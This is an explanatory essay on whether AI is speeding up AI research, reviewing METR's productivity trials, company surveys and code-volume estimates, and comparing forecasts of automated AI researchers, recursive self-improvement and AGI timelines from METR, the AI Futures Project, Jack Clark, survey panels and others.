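From August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to stay out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks he had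 to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to attract people who disliked working without AI. Participants who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, had trouble reporting how long each task took.

METR has good evidence that AI helps programmers more than it did in early 2025, but its best method of measuring this stopped working just as the effect became large enough to be interesting.

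Surveys are easier to run than trials. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median speed-up of threefold, but said the *value* of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The two figures differ because AI changes what people choose to do. If an agent takes six minutes to build a chart that would have taken an hour by hand, its user is ten times as fast at making charts. But if the chart wasn't worth an hour of work, the user has gained less than an hour's worth of research. The respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. They may have been right, since they were different people doing different work, but the trial gives us little reason to trust their memory.

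Anthropic's staff surveys have similar problems. The fourfold gain they reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people in the research teams, who counted only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, the claim means the company would get as much done without AI if every technical employee could fit four hours' work, including thinking and meetings, into each hour. It describes this as very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer choices. It also noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

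Counting finished work avoids some of these difficulties. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used this figure to estimate the uplift without relying on self-reported productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The estimate barely changes if code and other work are moderately good or bad substitutes for each other, because researchers would then have shifted their time between the two, and the amount of code already reflects that shift.

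The uplift estimate would fall considerably if the new code is worth less per line. In the 2025 trial, programmers who could use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code for their tasks. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by an amount near the middle of that range, the true increase in code is about 4.4 times and the uplift is about 2. People may also write code that isn't very useful because writing it is now quick and fun. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5, but noted that AI probably helps with other work too, which would raise the figure.

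This is far below Cotra's ten, but much of the gap arises because Kwa and Cotra are trying to explain different things. Kwa thinks a 3.5-fold uplift would double the pace of *research*, which is close to the fourfold uplift that Cotra's square root gives for the same goal. Cotra gets ten by asking what would double *overall progress* if compute grew no faster than before, and by allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The dates also differ, since Kwa's code figures stop in June and Cotra describes October. Even so, going from 2.5 to 10 in a few months would be remarkable. An acceleration somewhat smaller than METR's central estimate, combined with an uplift of perhaps 3 to 6, would fit most of the evidence better.

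### What other companies report

Other companies have published less about their pace of progress, and what they have published mostly describes how much AI they use. OpenAI, for example, reported a hundredfold increase in the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents. dprkay read from one of OpenAI's graphs that researchers near the top of the range were using about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Anthropic's statistics, such as the four fifths of its code that Claude writes and the 26% of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision, come closer to measuring results, but even they don't measure how much sooner better models arrive because of AI.

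In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

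In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that the latest leap in its models' abilities came from self-improvement, as Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026) reports. The company had released four Gemini models within a few months. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next models.

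Both accounts could be true, because AI can be a major source of progress without making progress faster. Suppose a company's researchers used to produce 12 improvements a year. The problems then get harder, and the same people can find only 8, but AI finds another 4. A third of the improvements now come from AI, and the pace hasn't changed. Naam suggests that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing, which would explain Google's October report quite well.

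Timing may also explain some of the difference. A tool adopted in the summer has little effect on a model whose training started in the spring, so an index of finished models can lag behind changes in how researchers work. But the two accounts are only weeks apart, and the company had credited compute for its best result in October. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking in an interview, not presenting measurements. The October report is better evidence of the pace until then, and the interview is mainly a reason to expect a different result when Google next measures it.

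The contrast between Google and Anthropic is harder to interpret. They use different indexes, and Google may delegate less, since only about 12% of its code changes needed no human help. Anthropic's more recent gains may also come partly from a change in training that a competitor made earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that began in 2024 and now covers METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which reinforcement learning trains to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents at the time, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, at different times. The leading edge of the industry has not doubled its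 pace twice, as we might expect if AI assistance had added a second doubling.

Nostalgebraist's explanation is a serious alternative to METR's because it relies only on public scores. It could also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes preferred a cause that Anthropic redacted but METR labels "non-AI". The two explanations differ on what has kept the pace high since then. METR says AI is now the main cause, and it has seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist hasn't. Without that evidence, outsiders can reasonably think AI's share is well below 80%.

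The size of the speed-up surprised people who follow these measurements closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kwa used Greenblatt's formula for combining labour and compute. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

### A faster steady pace or a self-sustaining one

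If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, the feedback loop is already strong enough to matter, but it may not be strong enough to sustain itself. The loop would double the pace that new staff and chips produce alone even if each 1% improvement in AI led to only another 0.5%, and a self-sustaining loop needs another 1%.

A stronger loop would also pass through a doubling on its way to a higher pace, so we can't tell from the size of the speed-up which kind of loop produced it. We also need to know whether the pace is still rising. On a graph of index scores, a steady pace is a straight line and a rising pace is a curve that bends upwards. METR's estimate compares two straight lines, one before October 2025 and one after, and noise in the scores could easily hide a bend in the second. dprkay suspects that the pace was only about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has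 reached 2 more recently. The weaker loop could also produce that rise, because it would take time to reach its final pace. dprkay also warns that people design new tests in response to new models, which could make a curve in the scores look straight.

The loop could get stronger if AI starts doing more of the research itself. For now it mostly helps people do theirs, and as METR understands it, AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. If it does, each new model would add more to the research than the last, and each improvement, which now leads to a further one half as large, might lead to a larger one.

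The absence of bottlenecks is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic was buying chips and hiring throughout the year, so METR could observe only that research hadn't run short of chips or staff while both were growing. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue after that growth stopped, and no company has tested this by stopping it. As long as staff and chips kept growing, even a second doubling, to four times the old pace, would require each 1% improvement to lead to only another 0.75%.

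## Forecasts of when and how fast

Companies are unlikely to stop hiring and buying chips just to test whether their improvement loop would keep accelerating, so any date has to be a forecast. Some forecasters extend a trend, which assumes that the causes of past growth will stay equally strong. Others simulate the process, which lets the causes change over time but requires the modeller to supply an equation for each one and guess any number that nobody has measured. Surveys combine many people's judgement, which cancels some individual errors but not shared ones. A single expert can use evidence that fits no equation, but nobody else can check how much weight the expert gave each piece.

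### From 27 hours to a working month

In Kinniment and colleagues' measurements, the best public models now reach a time horizon of 27 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times as long, or about 2.6 doublings. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a month in September 2027, or in June 2028 at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

The starting point is uncertain too. In a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. And OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on research tasks only a tenth as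 long as 27 hours. The table gives the month in which the time horizon would reach 167 hours, counting from METR's November update:

| Time horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 62 hours (2.3 times longer) | April 2027 | September 2027 |
| 27 hours | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 12 hours (2.3 times shorter) | January 2028 | February 2029 |
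| 2.7 hours (a tenth) | September 2028 | May 2030 |

The dates span three years, even though they all assume steady exponential growth. A tenfold error in the starting point delays the date by only one year at the faster rate and two years at the slower one.

Steady growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is doubtful, because some doublings may be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so a long-run average that includes the easier stretch is a poor guide to later growth.

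The result also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on easy-to-check programming tasks than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. It found no sign that the shortfall inside companies was growing rapidly. Naam disagrees, because OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly on the company's own work between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If he is right, the bottom row of the table is too optimistic, since it applies benchmark doubling times to real research. Newsroom America reports that models also still do worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

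Finally, the extrapolation doesn't account for anything that could change the rate, such as a shortage of chips or money, a government-ordered pause, or AI speeding up its own development. It also doesn't show what a month-long time horizon would be enough to achieve.

### What surveyed forecasters expect

One survey did cover what it would mean if AI could do month-long tasks. In a pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 people experienced in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The question was about *effective compute*, which combines the growth of training compute with gains in algorithms. If a developer uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large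 a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. METR then asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, and the experts' rose only slightly, to 20.5%. So the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would reach that level, and neither thought a threefold acceleration likely even if it did. These medians are rough, because there were only 18 participants and some seem to have understood the question differently.

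Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from the leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and were mainly meant to learn the reasons for the researchers' views. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, takes over parts of research and eventually runs whole research projects. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but sixteen voiced some doubt about explosive growth, and eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit.

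Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. Company researchers said they were confident because they had seen earlier objections fail, and sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress. Both explanations are plausible, and the interviews give no way to choose between them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through publications on recursive self-improvement, so the sample probably contains a higher share of people who take the idea seriously than AI research as a whole.

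A much larger panel gives much later dates, but for a different event. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. To qualify, a system has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation.

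The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that it happens, the experts' forecasts imply only about a 40% chance by then (half of 80%). Their uncertainty about the date is also wide, with a 25% chance before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065, again assuming it happens.

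### Jack Clark's 60%

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark personally estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", with no human involved. He puts the chance at 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model first, because the most advanced models cost far more and depend on many people.

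Clark relies on the combined trend in many public tests. In one, an AI has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code, and the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another, AI agents had to train small language models further after their initial training. By April 2026, models trained by the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for those trained by human experts.

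His forecast assumes that an AI good at the separate parts of research will soon be able to do all of it unattended. He thinks this requires little creativity, since most progress in AI is incremental. As evidence against his view, he wrote that no AI had produced a more impressive flash of insight in the ten years since DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a famously original move in 2016. This autumn's mathematical proofs have weakened that objection.

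### The AI 2027 authors' model

The best-known simulation grew out of a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027. That was the year they considered most likely, but their median dates were later because they thought long delays were possible. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, now maintains a mathematical model and revises its forecasts every few months. It uses three milestones:

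- *Automated coder.* A leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI researcher.* The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI.* AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all mental work.

A simplified version of the August 2026 model shows how it forecasts when the automated coder will arrive. It subtracts 1 from the uplift that AI gives to programmers, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, guessed that the uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.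 If the uplift in August was instead 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest reasonable figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

The full model also simulates research labour, experiments and computing power. In August the authors added the time it takes to train a new model, which made a very fast acceleration less likely in the simulation. They also estimated when the automated coder would arrive using AI companies' revenue and, separately, time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this reassuring, but he had guessed the inputs to each method himself, and the authors acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced such guesses.

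Then METR published its finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

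All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

Discarding the runs that don't fit is sound if the model's structure is right. But when an observation falls among the least likely few percent of a model's predictions, the structure may be wrong, in which case the surviving runs aren't a good guide either. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had failed and reached no firm conclusion. They also rely on a report from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

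In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to several steps in METR's analysis, after at first largely endorsing its findings. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold without any help from AI.

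He also tests the large uplifts that Anthropic's staff report. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best AI. OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies an uplift of only 1.3. This is weaker evidence against the sevenfold figure than it seems, because GPT-5.2 was already a capable programmer. The 1.3 figure leaves out the gains researchers already had with that model, which the sevenfold figure includes.

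Tadepalli's best objection is that even if AI automates AI research in 2027, it may lack the data to reach the last milestone, outdoing experts in medicine, law or management. METR's findings concern only AI research, so they give no reason to expect this last step to be quick.

### Where the forecasts really conflict

Quoted as bare dates, these forecasts seem to contradict one another completely. Most of them are about different events:

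| Source | Made | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years | 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) before 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panel members agree that affordable AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
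| Clark | May 2026 | AI could plausibly build its own successor alone | Over 60% by end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all mental work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Clark and the median panel member could both be right. An AI might train its own successor in 2028 but still do legal work badly or cost too much to replace a lawyer. Many panel members might also take years to agree that AGI had arrived.

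In the last row, the gap is too large to be explained by the panel's conditions about cost and agreement. AI 2027 says that AI may well beat the *top* experts more than twenty years before the panel's median date for beating a 90th-percentile professional, which is easier. Some of the gap may exist because the panel answered before this autumn's results. The rest comes from disagreement about whether automated AI research would quickly lead to AI that is good at everything else.

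### What people expect to see first

Tom Davidson takes the software loop seriously but is less confident than the AI 2027 forecast. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he separates when AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. METR's findings led him to expect automation much sooner but made him only moderately more confident in continued acceleration, which he says "could go either way". He argues that AI has already doubled the pace of progress while compute grew as before, so a shortage of chips can't entirely cancel out extra labour, though it might limit later gains. That inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right about experimental compute. Even without lasting acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

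If software drives the change, the first signs should appear inside AI companies. Their models would improve faster and faster without a matching increase in chips, while most people's jobs changed little.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower, more continuous change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. They think adoption will take decades because organisations have to change how they work and mistakes in fields such as medicine are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, since owners first had to redesign their buildings and production around it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we should first see impressive models whose economic effects lag far behind, then reliable products in one field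 after another and more people employed to supervise AI. When METR reported in November that models do worse on open-ended tasks, Kapoor said he wasn't surprised, according to Newsroom America.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the economy so far, where AI's effects on output and employment are still small. It fits AI research less well, because an AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt anything. Their account rules out a rapid loop of AI improving AI only if something slows the research itself, such as long experiments or a shortage of chips.

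Steven Byrnes expects something more sudden than either. In his 2025 essay series *Foom & Doom*, he doubts that language models will lead to generally superhuman AI, and expects somebody to discover a new design that learns as the brain's learning subsystem does. He thinks such a design would need surprisingly little computing power, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from one lifetime of experience. He guesses that once the design did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, which 30 people could finish in a year.

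Byrnes expects very few signs beforehand. The new design might look like a minor research project with poor test scores until shortly before it overtook everything else, and neither time horizons nor spending on data centres would give any warning, so his forecast is very hard to test in advance. The history of language models offers some evidence against it, because the largest known gains in their algorithms helped mainly in large training runs. But those gains all came from one family of designs, and the brain shows that a far more efficient design is possible. The software loop could also lead to Byrnes's jump, if AI systems doing research found the new design before people did.

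### How earlier forecasts fared

For decades, well-known forecasts predicted much faster progress in AI than occurred. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That same year, I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000.

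Lately, most forecasting errors have been underestimates of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups and by Todd himself. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, and experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Things they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen.

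Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, yet AI reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI did so in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

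Even forecasts for the next few months have been too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The medians were between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. A researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 thought a 40-hour time horizon might be five doublings away. At seven months each, those doublings would have taken nearly three years, but the best models had covered most of the distance within about fifteen months.

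These examples overrepresent work that a computer can score, because it is easier to write clear forecasting questions about it. AI has also improved fastest at this work. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now.

The AI 2027 scenario was only moderately too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change the scenario fits into 12 months would take about 18. By August the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70% to 90%. The scenario overestimated how quickly China would pool its AI projects, but underestimated revenue. It gives the largest AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion, by Todd's figures. Kokotajlo had written an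 earlier story about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that someone who missed the story's publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

That is a better record than most, but these forecasters have changed their dates a great deal. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. His colleague Eli Lifland wrote in August that he was glad to have chosen 2030 for a similar milestone when their original model gave December 2028. By November, Lifland expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

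Other people changed their forecasts in the same weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Most of these respected forecasters were responding to METR's report on Anthropic, so their moving in the same direction is weaker evidence than if each had found a separate reason. If the report's estimate is wrong, their forecasts are probably wrong too.
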